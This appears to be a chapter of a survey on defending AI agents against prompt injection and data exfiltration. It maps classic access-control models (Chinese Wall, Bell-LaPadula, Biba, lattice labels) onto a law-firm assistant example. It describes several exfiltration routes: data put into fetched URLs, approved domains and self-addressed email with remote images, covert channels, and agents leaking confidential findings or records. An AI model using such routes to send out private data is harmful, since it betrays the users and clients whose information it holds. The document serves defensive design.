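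The totals do not show how common such flaws are. The program left out 10.7 percent of the tools because it could not find their code. It considered only chains within one server, so it would miss the combinations of servers that Willison warned about. Servers with 50 or more tools produced 31 percent of the chain reports, but none of the 20 reports that the researchers tested. With its filters off, the program found 44 more flaws that the researchers could reproduce, but also far more false alarms. Its error rates are tolerable for deciding which tools to inspect, but an automatic gate that missed this many flaws would need other protection behind it.

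### Why a tool's class depends on how the agent uses it

Better labelling would not solve the whole problem, because the same tool can have different properties in different calls. Reading a web page gives an agent A, but it can also give the agent C. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that requesting a page sends the site the full address, which sites commonly log. An agent that can compose any address can therefore send private data to the site by putting it in the address. In the survey by Zhao and colleagues, only six confirmed tools counted as both bringing text in and sending it out, while 487 brought text in. Many of those 487 presumably let the agent choose the address.

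A shell is the extreme case because it runs whatever command the agent writes. Zhao and colleagues describe how this one tool could download a hostile page, read a file of secret keys, or upload that file, depending only on the command.

Tool t has a set of properties c(t, x) when the agent calls it with argument x. A label declared in advance must cover every argument the tool accepts, so it must be the union of c(t, x) over all those arguments. For a flexible tool, this union soon includes every property.

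| Tool | What it accepts | Properties |
|---|---|---|
| Web fetch | Any address | A, C |
| Web fetch | Stored copies of pages only | A |
| Inbox reader | Mail from any sender | A, B |
| Inbox reader | Mail from verified senders | B |
| File upload | Any local file, to whatever page is open | B, C |
| Shell with full access | Any command | A, B, C |

The firm can shrink a tool's label by restricting what the tool accepts, as the two rows for web fetch show. Checking each call could be more exact than using a label, but it requires more information than the call's arguments. Zha and colleagues found a browser server whose upload tool sent a local file to whichever site the agent had opened earlier. The upload call named the file but not the destination.

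Lists of approved destinations can also fail, because a reputable destination can still pass data to an attacker. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, January 2026) describes an agent that could contact only approved domains, one of which was a legitimate service where an attacker could also receive files. *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, May 2026) describes an agent that could email its own user without approval. Displaying such an email could load outside images and send data with the request, even though the email itself went only to the user.

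A case from July involved a web-reading tool that Anthropic had designed to prevent such leaks. The agent could not compose addresses, but it could follow links in pages it had already fetched, and its choice of links could reveal private details. Willison notes in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that Anthropic has since removed the ability to follow those links.

In all three cases the developers had restricted property C, and the restriction worked as written. Before approving a destination, they had checked whether the recipient was trustworthy. They also needed to check whether an attacker could observe any effect of the call. This is harder to determine, and the answer may change when someone else redesigns a website or an email program.

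### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode is an optional ChatGPT setting designed to restrict C. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it for business and institutional customers in February, and OpenAI began to offer it to personal accounts in June. The setting switches off or limits functions that could send data out, using fixed rules that do not depend on a model's judgement.

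OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* lists the setting's restrictions. ChatGPT can read only stored copies of web pages, so it sends no live request to the site. It may not show images in ordinary responses or retrieve them from the web. Deep research and agent mode, which lets ChatGPT act on websites, are unavailable. ChatGPT can't download files for analysis, but users can still upload their own.

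The result is close to Meta's AB configuration. Hostile instructions can still reach the model through a stored page or an uploaded file and make its answer wrong, but they have fewer ways to send private data out. Willison approved of the design because external communication is usually the easiest of the three powers to restrict without making the system far less useful. He also inferred that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined attacker.

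The list of lost functions shows how much the restriction limits the product, even if the other two restrictions would limit it more. OpenAI said in February that most users did not need the setting, which it aimed at people such as executives and security teams. Users can turn it off for a single chat, and it has no effect on network access in Codex, the company's coding agent.

Connected apps are the largest gap. On accounts that an organisation manages, Lockdown Mode does not automatically disable them, because some work depends on them. Administrators choose which apps and actions to allow, and OpenAI advises them to judge the risk of a write action by who can see the result. The risk is medium if only trusted people can see it, and high if the administrator cannot rule out that an attacker will see it, even when the app itself is trustworthy. Under this advice, the law firm could let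 the assistant save a note in a client's file if nobody outside the firm can open the file. The firm should not let the assistant send email to arbitrary addresses, so a lawyer would have to send the client's copy.

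## The Chinese Wall policy, where past access limits later access

Meta's one-way switches remove a power from a session because of what the session has already read. Financial firms have long applied a similar rule to people. A firm that advises competing companies must keep an analyst with inside knowledge of one company from advising that company's rivals, a barrier the industry calls a Chinese Wall. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) turned this practice into rules that a computer can enforce. British law required such walls at the time, and a firm that enforced them correctly had a defence against some criminal charges.

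### The rules for a market analyst

Brewer and Nash organize a firm's files at three levels. An object is a file about a single company. A company dataset contains all the objects about one company. A conflict-of-interest class contains the datasets of companies that compete with one another. In their example, the dataset for Bank A is in the class of banks, and the datasets for Oil Company A and Oil Company B are in the class of oil companies.

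The system also keeps a matrix N, with a row for each analyst and a column for each object. N(s, o) starts as false and becomes permanently true once analyst s has accessed object o. N therefore records past accesses, unlike Lampson's access matrix, which lists what each subject is allowed to do.

Write y(o) for the dataset that contains object o, and x(o) for its conflict-of-interest class. The simple security rule lets s access o only if every object o′ that s has already accessed meets this condition:

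y(o′) = y(o) or x(o′) ≠ x(o).

The analyst may open a new file only if each file they have already seen concerns the same company as the new one or belongs to a different class.

This rule alone would let information leak through a third company's files. Suppose one analyst has read about Oil Company A and Bank A, and another has read about Oil Company B and Bank A. Both have obeyed the rule. But if the first analyst copies Oil Company A's plans into the bank's files, the second analyst can read about both oil companies.

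A write rule blocks this route. Analyst s may write to o only if the simple security rule permits access and every object s has read either is in the same dataset as o or contains only sanitised information. Sanitised information is company data disguised so that readers cannot tell which company it describes. It has its own dataset and class, so every analyst can read it.

| Company data the analyst has read | Can read | Cannot read | Can write to |
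|---|---|---|---|
| None | All three datasets | None | Any of the three |
| Bank A | All three datasets | None | Bank A |
| Oil Company A | Bank A, Oil Company A | Oil Company B | Oil Company A |
| Oil Company B | Bank A, Oil Company B | Oil Company A | Oil Company B |
| Bank A and Oil Company A | Bank A, Oil Company A | Oil Company B | None |
| Bank A and Oil Company B | Bank A, Oil Company B | Oil Company A | None |

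The analyst may read either oil company's file first, but can then never read the other's. The order in which the analyst reads the bank's file and the chosen oil company's file doesn't affect what they can read later. However, once the analyst has read both of these files, they can't write to either.

This loss of write access is easy to miss because the original rules only imply it. *Brewer-Nash Scrutinised* (Capozucca, Cristiá and colleagues, 2024) makes it explicit by adding a second matrix that records current write permissions. When an analyst asks to read a second company's data, the system can either refuse or withdraw the conflicting write permissions. The paper suggests warning the analyst before withdrawing them, since some analysts would rather skip the file and keep their write access.

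### Four theorems and the number of analysts

Brewer and Nash derived four theorems from these rules:

- **T1:** Once a subject has accessed an object, it can access other objects only in the same company dataset or in a different conflict-of-interest class.
- **T2:** A subject can access at most one company dataset in each class.
- **T3:** If a class contains n company datasets, the firm needs at least n subjects for every dataset in it to be accessible to someone.
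- **T4:** Unsanitised information stays within its own company's dataset, while sanitised information can flow anywhere.

Under T3, a firm needs at least as many analysts as there are companies in its largest class. A firm that covers five car makers and two oil companies needs at least five. Five may not be enough, because the analysts choose their companies freely. If each picks a different car maker but all pick Oil Company A, nobody can open Oil Company B's files.

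T3 gives only the number of analysts needed to read everything. If the firm also wants someone able to update each company's files after reading them, it needs one analyst per company, because an analyst who reads a second company's data can no longer write anything. The firm with five car makers and two oil companies would then need seven analysts instead of five.

T4 had the weakest proof. Capozucca and colleagues note that Brewer and Nash never defined information flow precisely, and suspect that the proof reaches the desired conclusion without justifying it. Capozucca and colleagues supplied a definition and used software to check proofs of all four theorems, so the policy does have the properties Brewer and Nash claimed.

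### Whether fixed labels can express the policy

Brewer and Nash compared their policy with the Bell-LaPadula model, a military design in which labels on subjects and objects determine who may read and write what. An administrator could give each analyst a fixed list of datasets, one from each class, such as {Bank A, Oil Company A}. The labels would then enforce the wall, but the analyst could not choose the companies. If the administrator permitted every dataset, the analyst could choose freely but could also read about both oil companies. Brewer and Nash concluded that Bell-LaPadula can express either the mandatory part of the policy or the free choice, but not both.

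They also described a case where an analyst falls ill and a manager wants the analyst assigned to Oil Company A to take over the sick analyst's work on Oil Company B. This is safe only if the replacement has not yet opened Oil Company A's files, and a fixed label does not record which files an analyst has opened.

Sandhu (1992), in *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls*, replied that the difficulty came from treating a person and the programs that run for that person as one subject. He gave each person a label with one slot per class. The label starts empty and fills as the person reads. The system refuses any read that would put two companies in one slot. Each login session has its own fixed label, which can include some or all of the companies in the person's label. Bell-LaPadula's ordinary rules then govern the session.

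Suppose Jane has read about Bank A and Oil Company A. Under the original write rule, she now "cannot write at all". With separate sessions, she can log in to one for the bank, write her report, and then log in to another for the oil company. No program in either session can carry one client's data into the other client's files.

Sandhu considered that restriction unacceptable for people but reasonable for programs. The computer can't stop a dishonest consultant from passing on secrets by telephone, but it can stop a Trojan horse, a program with a hidden hostile function that runs with an honest user's rights.

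Sandhu's design works, but it gives a person free choice by changing their label as they read. The label in effect summarizes the person's row in N. So Brewer and Nash were right that fixed labels are not enough, but a system can add the missing history and still apply Bell-LaPadula's rules to each session.

### Conflicts that do not fall into separate classes

With conflict-of-interest classes, if A conflicts with B and B with C, then A must also conflict with C. Lin (1989), in *Chinese wall security policy*, objected that real conflicts often lack this property. Gupta (2009), in *Chinese Wall Security Policy*, a master's project that Lin supervised, gives the example of the Cold War, when the United States and Britain were both in conflict with the Soviet Union but not with each other. Putting all three in one class would create a false conflict between the two allies, and using two classes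 would put the Soviet Union in both, which the model forbids.

The usual fix replaces the classes with a list of conflicting pairs. The system denies an analyst access to any dataset that conflicts with one they have already accessed. According to Capozucca and colleagues, this idea is now mainstream, and a Unix implementation of the policy uses it.

Gupta requires that two companies never conflict with each other if both conflict with a third. This is too strict, because three rival banks all conflict with one another. The list of conflicts should allow both cases.

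The change also affects T3. The conflicts can be drawn as a graph, with a dot for each dataset and a line between each conflicting pair. If the dots are coloured so that no line joins two of the same colour, one analyst can handle all the datasets of each colour. The minimum number of analysts is therefore the minimum number of colours. The three countries need two analysts, one for the allies and one for the Soviet Union, whereas a single class would require three. When the conflicts do form separate classes, the colouring gives the same answer as T3.

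A law firm needs the more general version because its conflicts can have nothing to do with business sectors. Young's *The Chinese Wall Policy* gives the example of a lawyer who advises American Airlines and so should not advise United, which is a conflict within one sector. But a supplier may also be suing two of the firm's clients who have no quarrel with each other.

### An agent session as the analyst

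For an AI agent, the policy can treat each session as the analyst. The harness keeps a row of N for each session and updates it whenever the agent reads a file. When someone discards the context window, the harness can delete that row too, because the next session starts with none of the earlier information, whereas a human analyst can't unlearn what they have read.

This makes the policy much cheaper, because T3 now gives a minimum number of sessions, and a new session costs far less than a new analyst. The write rule also becomes tolerable, since the firm can open one session per client. But the lawyer who reads the output of both sessions still knows both clients' secrets. For this reason, Brewer and Nash warned against counting each of a user's processes as a separate subject.

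Sandhu's threat of a hostile program run by an honest person also covers an agent that has read an injected instruction.

Suppose the law firm serves both oil companies and a lawyer is working for Oil Company A. To apply the write rule to email, the harness treats each known address as part of a client's dataset and unknown addresses as belonging to no client.

| | Hostile trace | Honest trace |
|---|---|---|
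| Call 1: read Oil Company A's file | Allowed, and Oil Company B's files are now closed | Allowed, and Oil Company B's files are now closed |
| Call 2: read the inbox | Allowed, because the stranger's email contains no client's data | Allowed, because the email comes from Oil Company A |
| Call 3: send the file | Refused, because the address is outside Oil Company A's dataset | Allowed, because the address belongs to Oil Company A |

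The write rule separates the two traces without requiring the lawyer's approval, provided the firm already knows the client's address. It gives each file its own list of recipients, which Meta's AB design needed. The simple security rule alone would let both traces finish, because neither involves a second client.

The policy protects only confidentiality. After reading the stranger's email, the assistant could still write a false statement into Oil Company A's file, because that write stays within the client's dataset.

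An inbox is also harder to handle under the policy than a file, because it mixes many clients' messages. The harness has to treat each message as a separate object and filter search results before the model sees them. *PrivacyPeek* (2026) shows how easily an agent can read too much. An assistant asked to report a resident's review activity for one day also retrieved a 2020 record of the resident's disability and benefit payments. Its answer omitted the old record, but it revealed the record when asked a follow-up question. Under a Chinese Wall, such a stray result could also remove the agent's right to write, or bar it from the client it was supposed to help.

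Discarding the context gives a clean start only if nothing else carries information into the next session. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) examines OpenClaw, a personal agent framework in which one agent can serve several people and keep a shared memory, so information from one person can reach another. Its solution is to divide the agent into four, one for each trust relationship, with separate memory files, transcripts and search indexes.

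Sandhu had already noted that a user who has seen company data elsewhere should not start with an empty label. The model in Fehis, Nouali and Kechadi's *A New Distributed Chinese Wall Security Policy Model* (2016) can apply this to saved notes. A file takes on the reading history of anyone who writes to it, and anyone who reads the file takes on that history too. If a session reads about Oil Company A and then saves a note, any later session that opens the note cannot read Oil Company B's files.

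Their model also relaxes the original write rule. An analyst who has read about Oil Company A may write to the bank's file, but analysts who have read about Oil Company B can then no longer open that file. The relaxed rule prevents rivals' data from mixing, but it lets the oil company's secrets into the bank's file, which a law firm could hardly accept.

### Recipient limits that tighten as an agent reads

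The email version of the write rule lets the assistant write only to the client, but legal work also involves courts, expert witnesses and opposing lawyers. *Securing Agents Without Defeating Their Purpose*, by Oso, a company that sells authorisation software, proposes that after a lawyer's agent reads an email, it can write only to the participants in that thread. Oso argues that cruder rules prevent useful work. For example, an agent that cannot send anything after reading an email cannot reply to the client who wrote it.

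The rule also has to cover agents that read several messages. If the harness considered only the latest thread, the law firm's hostile trace would succeed, because reading the stranger's email would make the stranger a permitted recipient. The harness needs to keep only the recipients that every item allows. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, define such a rule. If R₀ is the initial set of permitted recipients and rᵢ is the set allowed by the i-th item the agent reads, then after n items the permitted set is

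R = R₀ ∩ r₁ ∩ … ∩ rₙ.

The agent may send a message only if all its recipients are in R. Suppose the assistant reads a thread between the lawyer, Oil Company A and an expert witness, then one between the lawyer, Oil Company A and its insurer. It can now write only to the lawyer and Oil Company A. R can shrink but never grow, so no further reading can unblock a message.

An attacker could exploit this. If only the stranger and the lawyer were allowed to receive the contents of the stranger's email, opening it would stop the assistant from communicating with the client. The firm could avoid this by letting anyone receive the contents of unsolicited mail, which contains no client secrets. This would not require the firm to trust the email, because Kravchenko and colleagues track the trustworthiness of data separately from who may receive it.

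Unlike a Chinese Wall, recipient limits would let the assistant read about both oil companies, after which it could write only to the lawyer. Neither client would receive the other's documents, but the assistant could use one client's secrets in its advice about the other. Brewer and Nash designed the simple security rule to prevent this. A firm with rival clients therefore needs both that rule and recipient limits.

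Kravchenko and colleagues also offer ways to continue when the limits block the agent's work. An authorised person or program can approve a single message without relaxing the limits for later ones. The agent can also read the restrictive material in a temporary branch. The branch starts with a copy of the current context and returns only a value from a fixed list. For example, the assistant could open a suspicious email in a branch and return "news" or "no news", so the email's text would never enter the main context. An injected instruction could still make the branch return the wrong answer.

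APPA was tested on 6,600 benchmark episodes. No attack succeeded in the 1,320 episodes that ran under attack with its protections on, and utility scores ranged from 64.2 to 91 percent. The lack of successful attacks is unsurprising, because the harness enforces the limits whatever the model does, as long as the labels are correct. The utility scores are more informative because they show that the loss of utility varied widely with the task.

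### Why a model's summary is hard to sanitise

Company data can cross a Chinese Wall only if it is sanitised. Brewer and Nash assumed that sanitising is possible and said that this had been confirmed in practice, but it requires enough data to prevent readers from identifying the source. If there are only two oil companies and their average output is 50 units, an analyst who knows that Oil Company A produces 40 can work out that Oil Company B produces 60.

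The write rule also bars anyone who has read unsanitised data from writing to the sanitised dataset. An analyst who has read a company's secrets therefore cannot publish the sanitised version, and the firm needs a trusted person or program exempt from the rules to do it. An AI agent that has read a client's file is in the same position, so its summary should remain in the client's dataset. Wei and Xiong draw a similar lesson from the Chinese Wall and related policies, whose restrictions stay with the data as it moves. A confidential document should not become shareable just because a tool has summarised it.

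A firm could use a second model as the sanitiser, but it would be hard to check that model's work. A model can express the same fact in new words, so removing names and copied phrases is not enough. *AgentCollabBench* (2026) counts such paraphrases as leaks when they carry private information from one task into another. Hints can also leak information. In a scenario from *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), an agent must protect a witness's identity from a senior manager, and even confirming that the witness works in the manager's department counts as a leak.

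*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes a leak during a negotiation between a supplier's agent and a customer's agent over service failures. To justify refusing a credit, the supplier's agent revealed the supplier's confidential finding about who had caused one of the failures. The final agreement passed all ten automated checks, but a separate judge of the conversation gave the supplier's agent only 4 out of 10 for disclosure. A firm that inspected only the finished documents would have missed the leak.

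*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) adds a content checker that is isolated from the agent and examines outgoing messages when checking the recipient is not enough. Isolation makes the checker harder to manipulate, but the checker still has to recognise a secret when it is expressed in unfamiliar words.

A fixed answer format limits what the model can reveal more firmly than free text does. If the model can return only one of k possible answers, each answer reveals at most log₂ k bits of information. A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit, but that is enough to disclose whether Oil Company A is about to be sold.

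## Bell-LaPadula and Biba, where labels forbid reading and writing together

The Chinese Wall needs a write rule because data can travel through a third company's files. Military computing had already addressed this problem by restricting where data may go. Secret material must not end up anywhere less secret, whoever moves it and by whatever route. Under this approach, someone labels each object, and the right to read one object conflicts with the right to write to another whenever data may not flow from the first label to the second. A firm with 500 confidential files and 1,000 outside email addresses has 500,000 forbidden pairs of rights, but it can derive them all from 1,500 labels instead of listing them.

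The best-known version comes from MITRE, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force. *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973) introduced the beginnings of a mathematical model of a secure computer, and later volumes in the series added the rule about reading and writing together.

### Levels, categories and dominance

A security label in this model, usually called a level, has two parts. The classification comes from an ordered list: unclassified, confidential, secret, top secret. The categories are a set of topics, such as {NATO, Nuclear}, that each require their own clearance. One level dominates another if it is at least as high in classification and includes all the other's categories:

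(c₁, K₁) dominates (c₂, K₂) exactly when c₁ ≥ c₂ and K₁ ⊇ K₂.

Sometimes neither level dominates the other. *A Discussion Of Formal Models* (Knowles, 1985) gives the example of (top secret, {NATO}) and (secret, {NATO, Nuclear}). Someone cleared only to the first level can't read a document at the second, even though top secret is the higher classification.

Each subject has a maximum level, its clearance, and a current level that the maximum must dominate. An officer with top secret clearance can therefore work at the unclassified level to write a public notice.

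### The simple security property and the *-property

Under the simple security property, a subject may read an object only if the subject's maximum level dominates the object's level. This is the ordinary clearance rule, and it applies to each access separately.

In its original form, the *-property (pronounced "star property") restricts the combination of accesses a subject may hold at the same time. The level of every object the subject has open for writing must dominate the level of every object it has open for reading. For example, a subject may read a secret file or write to an unclassified one, but it may not hold both accesses at once.

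Bell (1974) argued for this rule in *Secure Computer Systems*. A subject that can read a secret file and write to a lower-classified one might copy secret information into the lower file. That file's label would then no longer match its contents, and the system could no longer control who sees the information. So the system should refuse the combination, even though the subject might never copy anything.

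Comparing every pair of open files is laborious, so Bell replaced the pairwise test with a comparison against the subject's current level.

| Access | What the subject can do | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Read | See the object | The current level dominates the object's level |
| Append | Alter the object without seeing it | The object's level dominates the current level |
| Write | See and alter the object | The two levels are equal |

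In the example of the two key files, if the private key is secret and the public key file is unclassified, Process 1 can no longer read the first while writing to the second, although the access matrix permits both. Dominance is transitive, so if each subject in a chain passes data only to equal or higher levels, the data can't end up below its original level.

The *-property guards mainly against Trojan horses. A hostile text editor might copy every secret document its user opens into an unclassified file. The editor runs with the user's rights, so the access matrix and the clearance check both allow the copy. The *-property blocks it, whatever the editor's code contains. Bell's 1974 report gives the milder reason that a bug or an unexpected side effect might mix information by mistake. The rule covers both cases because it depends only on labels.

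### A program that reads, closes the file and then writes

The *-property as Bell stated it has a large gap. His report lists the rules by which the system answers requests, and the rules that apply the *-property consult only the accesses a subject holds at that moment. Suppose a program with secret clearance makes these requests:

1. It asks to read a secret file. Its current level is secret, so the system agrees.
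2. It copies the text into its own memory and gives up its access to the file. The system always allows this.
3. It asks to lower its current level to unclassified. The system checks that the program's clearance dominates the new level and that the new level suits every access still open. None is open, so the system agrees.
4. It asks to write to an unclassified file. The levels are equal, so the system agrees.

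The *-property holds at every moment, but the secret text may now be in the unclassified file. The program could have skipped the third request under the original pairwise test, which had no current level.

Knowles found the same gap in a 1976 version of the model. He warned that a system that lets programs change level must label each program's memory buffers and check them at every change. His design for a secure Unix avoids the problem by fixing a user's level for the whole login session, so anyone who wants another level has to log out first. Security researchers use the term "tranquillity principle" for a rule against changing labels during use.

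An AI agent goes through the first two steps every time it reads a file. The tool opens the file, copies its text into the context window and closes it. When the agent later sends an email, it has no file open, so a harness that applied Bell's rules literally would allow the email. The context window therefore needs its own label.

### The high-water mark in ADEPT-50

ADEPT-50, the early system that classified a program's output by what the program had read, already kept a suitable label. It handled classified work on an IBM mainframe shared by many users in the late 1960s. Weissman's *Security controls in the ADEPT-50 time-sharing system* describes how it gave each user's job a clearance. The job got the lower of the user's and the terminal's classification levels, and only the categories that both had. A user with top secret clearance at a secret terminal therefore got a secret job.

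The system also kept a high-water mark for each job, which Weissman compared to the ring that shows how high the water in a bathtub has been. The mark starts at the lowest classification with no categories. When the job opens a file with classification A and categories C, the system updates the mark's classification A_h and categories C_h:

new A_h = max(old A_h, A)

new C_h = old C_h ∪ C.

Any file the job creates gets the mark as its label. The system applies the mark again when the job closes the new file, in case the job has opened something more secret in the meantime. If a job opens a confidential NATO file and then a secret nuclear one, everything it creates afterwards is labelled (secret, {NATO, Nuclear}). Weissman acknowledged that the method tends to overclassify files created late in a job, but wrote that it rarely underclassifies. He wrote that all ADEPT's security controls together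 used one or two percent of processor time.

Users of ADEPT could lower a job's clearance during a session, but never below the high-water mark. A job that had opened a secret file therefore could not return to unclassified after closing it, though Bell's rules would have allowed this.

But ADEPT used the mark to label only new files. When a job asked to read or write an existing file, the system compared the file's label with the job's clearance, not with the job's mark. A job that had read a secret file could therefore write to an existing unclassified file if that file's owner allowed it, and the file would still be labeled unclassified.

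ADEPT recorded past reads but did not use the record to decide which existing files a program could write to, while Bell's rules restricted writing but kept no record of reads. A rule that combines the two designs raises a subject's label with each read and refuses any write to an object whose label does not dominate the subject's. This stops a program from evading the restriction by closing the file it read before it writes. It also supplies some of the access history that Brewer and Nash found missing from Bell-LaPadula.

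### Denning's lattice and the join

Dorothy Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) freed these ideas from military classifications. Her model needs only a set of labels, a relation that determines which labels data may flow between, and a way of combining labels. Sandhu (1993), in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, reviews the axioms:

- The set of labels is finite.
- The flow relation is a partial order. Data may always flow to an object with the same label. If it may flow from A to B and from B to C, it may flow from A to C. Two different labels can't each flow to the other.
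- There is a lowest label, from which data may flow anywhere.
- Any two labels have a join, which is the least label that both may flow to.

Labels that satisfy these axioms form a lattice. For military levels, the join takes the higher classification and the union of the categories. For example, the join of (secret, {NATO}) and (confidential, {Nuclear}) is (secret, {NATO, Nuclear}). The label (top secret, {NATO, Nuclear}) would also be safe, but it would needlessly exclude some readers.

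ADEPT's two equations compute a join, one file at a time. Kravchenko and colleagues' rule also computes a join when it shrinks the list of permitted recipients. Data is more secret when fewer people may receive it, so the join of two recipient lists is their intersection.

If a program computes a result from inputs labelled l₁ to lₙ, the result's label is

l₁ ⊔ l₂ ⊔ … ⊔ lₙ,

where ⊔ is the join. The program may store the result only in an object whose label this join may flow to.

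Denning also showed that data can flow without anyone copying it. Suppose x starts at 0 and a program sets x to 1 only if a secret bit is 1. If the bit is 0, the program leaves x unchanged, but anyone who reads x still learns the bit. So the label has to cover whatever influenced the decision to act, as well as the data the action used. An agent produces such flows whenever something it reads leads it to choose one tool call over another. Wei and Xiong therefore argue that labels must stay with data as agents generate new text from it and delegate tasks.

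### Biba's rules for integrity

Secrecy labels do not prevent damage to data. Under the *-property, an unclassified program may append to a secret file it cannot read, so a hostile program could add false entries to a secret report. Kenneth Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977) addressed this with a second kind of label, an integrity level that indicates how trustworthy a subject or object is. His strict rules reverse the directions in which Bell-LaPadula allows reading and writing between levels.

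| | Bell-LaPadula | Biba |
|---|---|---|
| A subject may read | Objects at its own level or lower | Objects at its own level or higher |
| A subject may write to | Objects at its own level or higher | Objects at its own level or lower |
| The rules prevent | Secrets from reaching less secret places | Untrustworthy data from reaching trusted places |
| If the subject's label can change | It rises when the subject reads something more secret | It falls when the subject reads something less trustworthy |

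Biba's rules also forbid a combination. A subject may not both read an untrusted object and write to a trusted one. Under the strict rules, a trusted program cannot read untrusted data at all, which would prevent an office assistant from opening most email. Biba also described a more flexible version, the low-water mark. If subject s has integrity i(s) and reads an object with integrity i(o), then its new integrity is

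min(i(s), i(o)).

The program can read anything, but once it has read something untrustworthy, it can no longer change anything trusted. This prevents a harm that the Chinese Wall does not, in which the law-firm assistant reads a stranger's email and then writes a false statement into the client's file.

A system can use secrecy and integrity labels at once. The join then takes the higher secrecy and the lower integrity, so each read either leaves the combined label unchanged or makes it more restrictive. Relaxing the label requires a deliberate exception, either declassification, which lowers the data's secrecy, or endorsement, which raises its integrity.

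### System Z

John McLean used a deliberately absurd example, System Z, to criticise the Bell-LaPadula model in *Reasoning about Security Models* (1987). When a subject requests any access, System Z lowers every subject and object to the lowest level and grants the request. Everything is then at the same level, so the simple security property and the *-property both hold. Although any subject can read any object this way, System Z starts in a secure state and moves only to other secure states, which is all the model's main theorem requires of a secure system.

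Bell (1988), in *Concerning “Modeling” of Computer Security*, replied that the criticism confused two meanings of "model". Models in computer security, as in engineering and the physical sciences, are abstractions that help people analyse a problem. He thought the criticism relied on the meaning used in the foundations of mathematics, and that it also contained errors of reasoning.

Bell's specific rules are a better defence than this reply, because a system built from them could not behave like System Z. None of the rules in his 1974 report lowers the label of an existing object. The 1976 version, as Knowles restates it, lets subjects change objects' labels, but a subject without special trust can only raise them.

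McLean was still right that the definition of a secure state is too weak, because it does not limit how labels change between states. A program can exploit the same weakness on a smaller scale by reading a secret, closing the file and lowering its own level, which Bell's 1974 rules allow. A definition of security for agents therefore has to cover whole sequences of actions, or at least forbid a session's label from becoming less restrictive without authorisation.

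### Trusted subjects

Some useful work requires moving data to a lower level, such as publishing a report after a censor has removed the secrets. Bell's 1974 revision therefore exempts trusted subjects from the *-property. Someone must first show that the subject will not mix information in the way the rule is meant to prevent. Trusted subjects still need the right clearance and entries in the access matrix.

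The exemption leaves the hardest problem, deciding what a trusted program may release, largely outside the model's proofs. But if only a few small programs are exempt, reviewers can study those closely and rely on the *-property to contain the rest. The defence is much weaker if ordinary work requires so many exemptions that large programs become trusted.

Knowles found that the rules could easily create this pressure. The model requires a file to be at least as secret as the directory that contains it, because users reach a file through its directory. Anyone not cleared for the directory could not reach a less secret file inside it. To create a file, a user must be able to write to the directory, so the directory must be at least as secret as the user's current level. To edit the file, the user must be at exactly the file's level. In symbols,

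level(user) ≤ level(directory) ≤ level(file) = level(user),

so all three levels must be equal. Otherwise, the user has to change level between creating a file and editing it. Knowles asked, "What ever happened to multi-level security?" His solution was to relax the rule for directories instead of trusting more users. A directory could contain names at several levels, and each user would see only the names of files they could read.

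A language model would be a poor choice for a trusted subject. Nobody can demonstrate that it will never mix information of different levels, because text it reads can change what it does.

### Covert channels and labels that only rise

A covert channel carries information through something that the system does not treat as data. Suppose a secret program and an unclassified program share a directory. To send a 1, the secret program creates a file with an agreed name; to send a 0, it does nothing. The unclassified program then tries to create a file with the same name and learns the bit from whether the system refuses. Neither program has broken a rule about reading or writing files. Knowles avoids this particular channel by also offering directories in which every file has the same level.

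Knowles and Sandhu both treat covert channels as outside the scope of these models. That is reasonable for a model of file access, but a system proven to obey the *-property may still leak information. An agent could leak it in a similar way, for example by choosing which of two harmless public pages to fetch.

The other common complaint is that labels rise too easily. A join can't become less restrictive as inputs are added, so a long session tends towards a label that few people are cleared for. If the law-firm assistant reads one file from each of five clients, its context has all five clients' categories, and so does any note it then writes, even one about the office printer. Weissman defended the high-water mark on the grounds that most new files are made from existing ones. This argument works well for an agent's summaries but poorly for messages unrelated to the files.

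As with a Chinese Wall, a new session is free of the old one's restrictions if nothing carries over between them. Within a session, the label can fall only through an authorised exception.

### The label of the law-firm assistant's context

To apply these rules, the firm marks client files as secret and trusted. It marks outside mailboxes as public and untrusted, because it can't control what happens to a message after it leaves. Emails from outside are untrusted, whoever appears to have sent them. The lawyer's request is trusted and, for simplicity, public. The harness also labels the context window, and after each read it updates that label to its join with the label of the data read.

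| | Hostile trace | Honest trace |
|---|---|---|
| The lawyer's request | Public, trusted | Public, trusted |
| After call 1, which reads the client file | Secret, trusted | Secret, trusted |
| After call 2, which reads the inbox | Secret, untrusted | Secret, untrusted |
| Call 3, which sends the file outside | Refused | Refused |

The secrecy label blocks the outgoing message in both traces, and would have blocked it right after call 1, before the assistant had read any email. The integrity label alone would allow the theft, because Biba's rules let an untrusted subject write to an untrusted object such as the stranger's mailbox. After call 2, it prevents the assistant from altering the client's file or other trusted records. If the firm also wants the integrity label to restrict email, it can classify the sending function as a trusted object, because messages go out in the firm's name.

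The two traces have the same labels at every step, so no rule based on these labels alone can allow one and refuse the other. The honest trace needs an exception because the client is entitled to see the file and the general public is not, and the label "secret" does not record this. Someone with authority has to declassify the file for this recipient. The lawyer partly does this by asking for the file to go to the client. But the address came from an untrusted email, so someone also has to endorse the address, for example by checking it against the firm's records or telephoning the client.

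The assistant should not be able to grant the exception. If the firm made the assistant a trusted subject, the assistant would be exempt whether it was following the lawyer's instruction or the stranger's. The exception should also cover only the file itself, which the harness can attach unchanged. If it covered any message the assistant wrote to the client, the message could include other secrets from the context.

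Categories would let the firm authorise some exceptions in advance. It could give each client a category and clear the client's known mailbox to receive data in that category. This would separate the two traces as the Chinese Wall's write rule does. An address that first appears in the client's latest email would still need someone's approval.

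## The confused deputy and the case for tying each right to a request

Labels could not separate the law firm's two traces because the traces differ only in what the lawyer asked for. Another line of research starts with the request and tracks who supplied the right that a program uses to carry it out. The standard example is from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, where a user destroyed the billing records through a non-malicious program. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) described the incident about eleven years after it happened, with some inessential details changed.

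### How a compiler overwrote the billing records

The program was a compiler, which translates source code into a form the computer can run.

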